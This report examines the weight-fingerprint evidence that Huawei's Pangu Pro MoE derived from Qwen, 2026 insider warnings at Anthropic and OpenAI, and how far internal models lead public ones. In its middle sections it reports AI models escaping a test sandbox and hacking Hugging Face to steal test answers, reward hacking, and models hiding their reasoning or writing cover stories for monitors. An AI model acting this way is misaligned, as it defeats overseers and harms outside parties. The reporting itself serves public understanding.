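2. They rescaled each curve by subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation, so that only its shape counted.
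3. If one model had fewer layers, they stretched its curve to match by filling in values between the known points.
4. They calculated the correlation between the two models' curves for each matrix. A correlation of 1 means the curves have the same shape, and one near 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Suppose a model with four layers has spreads of 2, 3, 2.5 and 4.5, and another has 4, 6, 5 and 9. Each spread in the second model is twice the one in the first, so the curves are identical after rescaling and their correlation is 1. A third model with spreads of 3, 2, 4 and 2.5 has a correlation of about −0.45 with the first.

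The method relies on the curve surviving further training, and there is some reason to expect that it does. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning, which trains a model for a particular purpose, mostly changes the weaker patterns in its weights and leaves the dominant ones alone. Yoon and colleagues also checked models of known parentage. Nvidia's Nemotron had almost the same curves as the Llama model it came from, and an openly upcycled Qwen model still strongly resembled its parent.

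The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward parts of Pangu and Qwen, which process each word's information after the attention step, were also very similar.

### Objections to the comparison

The fingerprint records only how widely a model's weights are spread, so two models with different weights can have the same fingerprint. A more direct test compares individual weights in matching positions. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that a compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its original on such a test, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

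Models may also resemble each other because they learned from similar text. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, trained four small models using two sets of random starting weights and two collections of text. Only models with the same starting weights showed a significant match, but models trained on the same text could develop similar features in their attention matrices, which Yoon and colleagues relied on most.

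However, if similar text and design were enough to explain the Pangu result, models within the Qwen family should match each other about as closely. Their correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The top of that range is close to 0.927, which weakens this argument, though in some of those pairs one model may have been derived from the other. Zhang and Goldstein note, for example, that Alibaba's technical report leaves it unclear whether Qwen2.5-7B was derived from Qwen2-7B.

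The method has done well in independent tests. Zhang and Goldstein ran it on a benchmark of model pairs with known relationships, and it classified 99.6% of them correctly. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of unrelated pairs, it caught 99.2% of the related ones. But at that false-alarm rate, an investigator who compared an original model with twelve possible parents would have about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99¹²) of at least one false match, assuming the errors were independent. This is why Bin Adil and Aamir, who built their own tool after the Pangu dispute, treat a false accusation as a worse failure than a missed copy.

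Someone can disguise a copied model by rescaling its weights. If they multiply the query weights in one layer by ten and divide the key weights by ten, the two changes cancel out and the model behaves as before. Using a different factor in each layer changes the shape of the curves. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the two matrices together and taking the fingerprint from the product. In their tests, this method scored a rescaled copy of Llama 2 at 0.976 against the original, while a simpler method that compared weights directly scored it at 0.597. Rescaling can hide a copy, but it doesn't explain why two supposedly independent models match.

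*Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that critics also accused Huawei of repackaging Qwen's code and architecture. Shared code would be weak evidence of copied weights, because a company can train a model from scratch using others' published code. It would also fit Huawei's account, since the company had acknowledged using open-source code.

HonestAGI weakened its own case. It deleted the analysis from GitHub, though an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Yoon and colleagues give the size of Pangu's training text as 13 trillion units in one place and 15 trillion in another. They also write that the model's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", but a correlation between weights cannot show what the contributors knew.

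Bin Adil and Aamir recall that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. Zhang and Goldstein later included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models, but they classed its origin as unclear and did not accuse Huawei of copying.

The correlations make it more likely than not that Pangu Pro MoE inherited some of its weights from Qwen. The anonymous author's account supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because it was circulating only after HonestAGI had made the accusation public. Testing the wider claim about renamed models requires a separate comparison for each model, which outsiders can make only where Huawei has published the weights. Comparing weights would not reveal whether a company had distilled its model from a rival's. Huawei's training records could show whether Pangu Pro MoE began with random weights.

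## Warnings from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

In 2025, insiders mostly complained that companies exaggerated. In 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI warned that AI was becoming too powerful to control, and their chief executives publicly agreed with much of this. Most of the year's statements were about the speed and danger of AI development in general. Only an Axios report of 24 November, which cited more than two dozen sources, was mainly about unreleased models.

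The warnings began in February, when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, partly to write poetry, and warned that "the world is in peril". An OpenAI researcher resigned the same week over ethical concerns, and Hieu Pham, another OpenAI employee, wrote on X that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious harm. Sharma and Pham described their own fears, and neither is known to have given details of an unreleased model.

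### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research model. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI said it had never meant to release the research model and had since deactivated it.

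On 28 July, employees of competing AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research at all the leading companies at once. They wanted the option to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

By that evening the letter had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist. Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, who had signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024, also signed this letter. Ziegler was by then an Anthropic employee.

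Almost half of the 13 people behind "A Right to Warn" had stayed anonymous, whereas 867 signatories of the new letter gave their names. They had less to fear, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 people preferred not to be named, many of them from those two companies.

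The letter's signatories wrote little about capability, only that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Anthropic had already said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code and that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors. The signatories also warned of a "real risk" that AI's abilities would outrun people's capacity to understand or control it, but this was a forecast. The letter contained no inside information and had the employers' support, so it was a joint appeal rather than whistleblowing.

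The statement is better evidence of what staff believe, though its signatories disagreed more than its text suggests. Seventy of them left comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace development could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

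The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in his post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, along with criticism from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares objected that the phrase "emerging risks" could refer to models that break out of tests today or to machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was right because it attracted more signatures. As a result, a signature shows support for preparing to slow down but reveals little about how likely the signatory thinks a disaster is.

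Signatories were also a minority of staff at each company. Thezvi quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's on the first day. Some other employees may not have seen the letter by then, and the total number of signatories had passed 1,300 by September.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow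 the AI race*.

That night Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability, and he used "self-improving" to mean AI that designs and trains its own successors.

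Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported him under their own names. Evan Hubinger led its alignment research, and Samuel Marks led a team working on how to oversee AI models. Marks stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted all three, and a newsletter's archive has the full text of Marks's post.

| Speaker | Capability | Control | Colleagues' beliefs |
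|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI systems will soon be superhuman and able to "hack anything" | Neither company is acting responsibly | People building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and many executives sound calmer in public than in private |
| Hubinger | No specific claim | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one | "We" believe AI could kill all humans, and his own estimate is above 10% within the next decade |
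| Marks | AIs from several developers recently hacked their way out of tests and into real companies | Developers can nudge AIs towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them | The more senior the employee, the more concerned, and many staff desperately want to slow down |

Coxon's statement about capability was a prediction, which he supported with progress that he said "we have all witnessed". Someone in his job probably knew how the next models compared with the public ones, but he named no model and gave no result. The companies had already disclosed the hacking that Marks mentioned. So none of the three revealed how large the capability gap was between unreleased and public models.

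Their statements about control were more informative, particularly Hubinger's. He led the work he was describing, and saying that Anthropic had no plan did not obviously benefit the company. Anthropic could answer him by publishing a plan. Marks described the nearest thing to one, which is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's systems. But if the first of those systems is subtly misaligned, it may pass the misalignment on to its successors.

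In an interview with Axios the day after he resigned (*Scoop*, 2026), Coxon also said that models knowing they are being tested, and thinking about it, had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* independently supports this part of his account.

The claims about private beliefs are harder to check, but several witnesses supported them. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". However, all three supporters worked on safety at Anthropic, and people who worry about AI are more likely to choose that work. Their support is weaker evidence about beliefs at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which fits poorly with his claim that the people building AI earnestly fear it.

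Hubinger also confirmed less than it first appeared, because Coxon was writing about the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate ran to 2036. His figure of above 10% doesn't suggest that he had seen something extraordinary, since people without access to any 2026 model had given similar numbers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than those answers because the survey set no ten-year limit.

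### What Coxon was objecting to

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, though he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule or a promise. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually force companies to do so. He had joined Anthropic from OpenAI earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and still thought its efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his Wall Street Journal interview. But he no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AI with general human-level ability without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

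Under Near and Miceli's definition, this makes him closer to a dissenter than a whistleblower, unless racing towards superintelligence is itself illegitimate for a company. He evidently thought it was. In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, he called the race an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat. Richard DeGeorge's account of whistleblowing fits his case better because it requires serious harm but not wrongdoing.

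Coxon was fairly hopeful about a remedy. He thought that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more practical, but that preventing a global race would be harder and might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Coxon had little to gain financially from the warning. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest, and so gave up any shares he would have received. Kokotajlo's sacrifice in 2024 was larger in one respect, because he believed he was giving up equity he had already earned. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

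Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. A similar post by Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team until May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew about a million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributed the difference largely to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres in the meantime. He also cited research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

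The warnings drew the attention of politicians, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to restrict advanced AI. Four days before Coxon resigned, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws had urged the companies to slow down together, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). The Trump administration was not persuaded, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the resignation that the United States could not pause because China would not.

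### The chief executives agree, up to a point

On 12 September Amodei, Coxon's former chief executive, made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought the damage had been small only because the agents' abilities were limited. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

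His plan had three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents, and Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law got in the way.
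- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Hubinger agreed the same day, writing that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", in a post that Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) reproduces. Altman supported Amodei and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That might reduce misuse, but it would widen the capability gap and leave the models running inside the companies, where the Hugging Face attack had begun.

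In 2022, Google called Lemoine's claim "wholly unfounded" and fired him. Amodei, by contrast, took four days to publish an essay in which he shared Coxon's main fear, though the reasons he gave dated from the summer and he may have decided to write it before Coxon resigned.

Amodei did not accept everything Coxon had said. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to put caution ahead of speed, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that neither company was acting responsibly. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubted whether the companies' conduct matched their words, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits.

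It is unclear whether Anthropic disciplined anyone over the September posts. Hubinger seems to have kept his position, since Axios still described him as the company's alignment lead in late November. His case is hard to compare with Lemoine's because Lemoine had published an internal document, whereas Hubinger and Marks gave opinions and mentioned incidents that were already public. Anthropic's apparent tolerance of that does not show how it would treat someone who published an unreleased model's test results.

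The call for a slower pace had less effect on governments. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, who had by then started work at Anthropic. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considered a pause neither feasible nor desirable. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed "common limits" for the industry, with progress beyond them depending on how well companies understood their models' behaviour. He also published figures on OpenAI's progress in pre-training.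 Altman called this the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

### The Axios report of 24 November

Two days later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates". This was the year's most direct claim about unreleased models, and its several allegations varied widely in how well they were supported.

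Her sources said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. Public evidence also suggests that the unreleased models were more powerful. A mathematician at Anthropic had just presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. He produced the proof with an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

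The size of the gap is less certain, because "far more powerful" does not quantify it. The sources also described rapid gains in science, cybersecurity and AI research, but the examples of new abilities came from mathematics. In 2024, o1 showed that a model can improve greatly in mathematics while improving much less at ordinary writing. Mills also wrote that no internal model had yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

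The sources also said that these advances had made the models "difficult, if not impossible" to contain or control in internal tests. That phrase could describe a model that ignores an instruction once in a thousand trials or one that breaks out whenever it can. Testers sometimes weaken a model's restrictions to learn what it will try, so a failure in a test does not always mean that the normal safeguards would have failed. But the Hugging Face attack began in a test and ended in another company's systems, so nobody can dismiss the claim just because tests are artificial.

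The sources attribute part of the trouble to reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used to train o1. If cheating earns a higher score than honest work and the scoring program misses it, training strengthens the cheating. A more capable model finds more ways to cheat, so the method that improves the model can also make it harder to control. Researchers have known about this problem for years, but the sources now allege that it is growing faster than researchers can fix it.

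The most serious allegation concerned the chain of thought, which researchers check for signs that a reasoning model is about to break a rule. Mills's sources said that advanced models were showing less of their reasoning, and that the most advanced internal ones had sometimes hidden it entirely or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people checking.

A more capable model may write out less of its reasoning because it needs fewer steps, so shorter reasoning isn't necessarily concealment. A cover story is concealment, but to recognise one, researchers must have had other evidence of what the model was doing, such as actions that contradicted its stated reasoning. Mills did not describe that evidence or say how often it was found. If the allegation is true of models that companies already use for their own work, earlier reassurance based on reading those models' reasoning is less reliable.

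One researcher told her that if companies built models smarter than people, the models would "be able to trick us successfully". The researcher was describing possible future models, though some later coverage could leave readers with the impression that today's internal models are already fooling their makers.

### The dispute inside the companies

Employees disagreed over what to do. Some thought the control problem was solvable, while others wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only or to stop training new ones. Accounts from more than two dozen people who know about the debate are good evidence that it is happening. But they cannot show that "many employees" hold a particular view, because the two companies had about 16,000 staff between them in July and some of the sources worked at neither.

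Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profit over safety. Marks had written in September that the most senior people were the most concerned. Both accounts could be true if Marks mainly meant senior researchers, or if executives are frightened but their staff think they are doing too little.

Mills's article contains no test scores or failure rates, and it doesn't quote or reproduce any internal documents about the models. It doesn't name the models that supposedly hid their reasoning. It also doesn't give the number of sources from each company, how many had worked with the models themselves, or how many described the cover stories. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Mills's article also lacks a response from executives to the allegation about profits.

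The sources' anonymity is understandable, because describing how a particular unreleased model behaved in tests would probably mean disclosing confidential information. Hubinger could speak under his own name because he was expressing a general fear that his chief executive largely shared.

Neither company denied the report in the replies that Axios published. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. The spokesperson added that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

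These replies fit the sources' account but confirm none of the details. OpenAI addressed releases, while much of the alarm concerned models that may never be released. Anthropic addressed that point directly, and its answer also counts against one of the solutions Mills described, in which companies would keep their best models and sell only limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Researchers warned that even internal testing and use were risky, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had similarly objected, in his comment on the July letter, that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, beyond independent scrutiny.

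Critics quickly called the report scaremongering, and Freedom Bunker introduced it as "AI FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. In Congress, the response came mainly from Democrats. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. Representative Greg Casar of Texas urged his party to make oversight of AI companies a priority and said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. At a hearing, members could ask for the test results and failure rates missing from the report, but the sources would risk being identified if they provided them.

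## How far internal models have been ahead of public ones

The sources who spoke to Mills called Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones but gave no measurements. Some ten days later, on 4 December 2026, Anthropic published figures that put its best internal model roughly three to six months ahead of its best public one, depending on how fast one assumes public models improve. The company took these measurements itself, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders can compare the dated figures with what it releases later.

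### Lags, gaps and months

The release lag and the capability gap are easy to confuse because people express both in months. Suppose a company has a working version of a model called Heron in January and releases it in December. The release lag is eleven months, but if a rival releases an equally good model in June, the capability gap closes then. If a company finished a model last week that is much better than any public one, it has a wide capability gap but almost no release lag so far.

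Outsiders can calculate the lag only after the release. They can calculate the gap for any date on which they have scores for both models:

gap in months = (best internal score − best public score) ÷ monthly progress of public models

If the internal model scores 120, the best public model scores 114, and public models gain two points a month, the gap is three months, which is how long public models would take to match the internal one.

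The calculation needs a scale on which each point represents about the same amount of progress, and percentages on a single test don't provide one. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many tests into one score. The index relies on item response theory, a method examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, and a model is more likely to pass the further its ability exceeds the difficulty. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on that group, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests. Most of the tests are internal, so outsiders cannot rerun them, and the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's own.

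### The exposure of Mythos

The existence of the first 2026 model for which outsiders could estimate a gap was revealed by mistake. Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos in a publicly searchable location, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. The company's publishing software made uploads public unless somebody changed a setting. Anthropic blamed "human error" and blocked public access to the files after Fortune told it about them.

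The draft announced that Anthropic had finished training Mythos, which it called "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". It said the model was far better than any other at attacking computer systems, and that Anthropic planned to give it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their defences. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing the model with early-access customers and considered it a "step change". Other files described a retreat in the English countryside where European chief executives would try out unreleased Claude abilities.

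This was a leak by the definitions used earlier, since nobody had meant to reveal anything. It was better evidence than most of what insiders have said deliberately, because the draft contained Anthropic's own description of the model, written for publication, and the company confirmed its main points when asked. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 vetted partners working on computer security access to the model, now called Claude Mythos Preview.

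### How many months ahead was Mythos Preview?

The best public Claude at the time was Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the index scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6 and found that they had risen by about 13.6 points a year, or 1.13 a month. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line. If Opus 4.6 itself was on the line, the rest is arithmetic:

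1. In the two months after Opus 4.6, ordinary progress would have added about 2.3 points.
2. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that, so it led Opus 4.6 by about 8.1 points.
3. Dividing 8.1 by 1.13 gives a gap of about seven months.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the same scores, gives a slightly higher figure. Both estimates compare Mythos Preview only with other Claude models. If a rival's public model was better than Opus 4.6 in April, the gap between Mythos Preview and the best public model was smaller.

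The same calculation doesn't work on a test that the best models have nearly mastered. Mythos Preview scored 94.6% on a science test written for people with doctorates. Every leading model was already scoring between 91% and 95%, and Mythos Preview was less than half a point ahead of the next two, so a reader who looked only at this test would conclude that Anthropic had made hardly any progress.

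Item response theory explains why. In a simple version, a model's chance of passing is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

For a test with a difficulty of 0, raising a model's ability from 0 to 2 lifts its expected score from 50% to 88%. Raising it from 4 to 6 is an equal improvement in ability, but lifts the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%. As scores approach 100%, both the lead used in the calculation and the monthly progress it is divided by shrink towards zero, so a single badly marked question could change the answer by months.

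A test without a maximum score can have a similar problem. METR measures models by how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks they can complete. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. GPT-4 had managed 4 minutes in March 2023, so the length had been doubling about every 4.7 months. At that pace, the range for Opus 4.6 covers about 17 months of progress, more than twice the gap that Mythos Preview created.

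### How long companies held models back

| Model | First evidence of an internal version | Public release | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, released as Bard | May 2021, when Google demonstrated it | March 2023 | At least 22 months |
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Q*, apparently released as o1-preview | Mid-2023, first convincing results | September 2024 | About 14 months |
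| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | July 2025 | Unclear | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos | February 2026 | June 2026 | About 4 months |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said it had spent six months making the model safer, which implies that a working version existed by about September 2022. Microsoft's 2022 test on Bing users in India is separate evidence that the model worked by the end of that year. Bard ran on a much smaller version of LaMDA, so the 22-month lag is for the technology rather than for a particular set of weights.

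The starting date for o1 comes from Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), which says that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and "Szymon" spent that night at the office wondering how to alert people to what it meant. The Information credited Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with building Q*, so RLSlow was probably the same work or close to it. The mid-2023 results came from a promising experiment, not a usable model, so the lag between the first usable version of o1 and its public release was probably much shorter than 14 months.

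In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The company said it did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. It is unclear which later product, if any, has that model's abilities.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so. For the partners who received Mythos Preview in April, the lag was only about two months. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in February, so by Amodei's account it already had some version of Mythos that month, while it was selling Opus 4.6 as its best model.

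GPT-4 and Mythos are the most comparable cases, and their lags of six and four months give no sign that companies are holding finished models back for longer, though two cases are too few to establish a trend. When Anthropic later delayed a training run, Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule. The same objection applies to most of the table, because companies supply most of the dates on which their internal models first worked and can choose which version counts as the first.

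### Models that nobody planned to release

A release lag applies only to models intended for release. Companies also train models for research or internal use, and these can be better than anything on sale even though no release is planned.

Anthropic described an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, in an August 2026 risk report that Axios summarised in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data. Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trained many exploratory versions that it didn't intend to release.

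Anthropic was less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The company's private tests now had the same problem as the science test, so even people with full access to Model 2 could not say precisely how much better it was.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds training dates from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also learned of an unreleased model from 2022, the year before the first public Claude.

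Internal models can still affect public ones. If Model 2 generates training data for a later Claude, customers get some of the benefit without access to Model 2 itself, much as they would if the company had distilled it. They may also get some of Model 2's faults.

The unreleased models that have attracted the most attention produced the year's famous proofs, such as Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's Millennium Prize announcement, which Axios reported, came five days after the company released GPT-6 Astra, so its best public model was already behind an internal one at release. An unreleased OpenAI model was also involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

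A correct proof is excellent evidence that an internal model can do something remarkable, but poor evidence of how far it is ahead of public models, because it comes without a comparison. Few outsiders can pay to give a public model as many attempts, or as much computing power per attempt, as a company can give its own. For example, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, has argued that public models such as GPT-5.5 could show the same ability with enough computing power and supporting software, according to Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a summary of an interview with him. If he is right, part of the apparent gap between internal and public models comes from differences in how much is spent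 on running them.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki published a different kind of measurement in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before it is trained to answer questions. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that did come next, average these logarithms and drop the minus sign. The result is the log-perplexity, also called the pre-training loss.

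Suppose a passage has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the log-perplexity is

−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI measures this on its internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. Anthropic later placed the results beside scores on its capability index. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists many of them.

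| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | Unknown |

The unreleased model was therefore 0.029 ahead of the best public one. Microsoft reported 0.819 for one of its own models on the same test and described that as in the same "ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by July. If GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 0.819, GPT-6.2 Astra's score was about 0.06 lower four months later. At that rate, the unreleased model's lead was about two months. This estimate is rough because it relies on Microsoft's loose comparison rather than a measured score for GPT-5.6 Sol.

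Pachocki also wrote that groundbreaking mathematical results began when OpenAI upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. GPT-6.2 Astra, which the public was using by November, scored 0.761, so its pre-training was about as good as that of the model behind those first results. OpenAI's researchers may, however, have trained the internal model differently after pre-training or let it reason for longer.

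The most important of several reasons not to rely on perplexity alone is that it can miss gains from reinforcement learning. In the table, GPT-4o and o1 have the same log-perplexity, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index because of its reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives this as one of his main objections to using perplexity as an industry-wide limit. GPT-4.5 would reach such a limit before o3, although o3 is more capable. An internal model could also be far ahead of the public ones while having the same perplexity.

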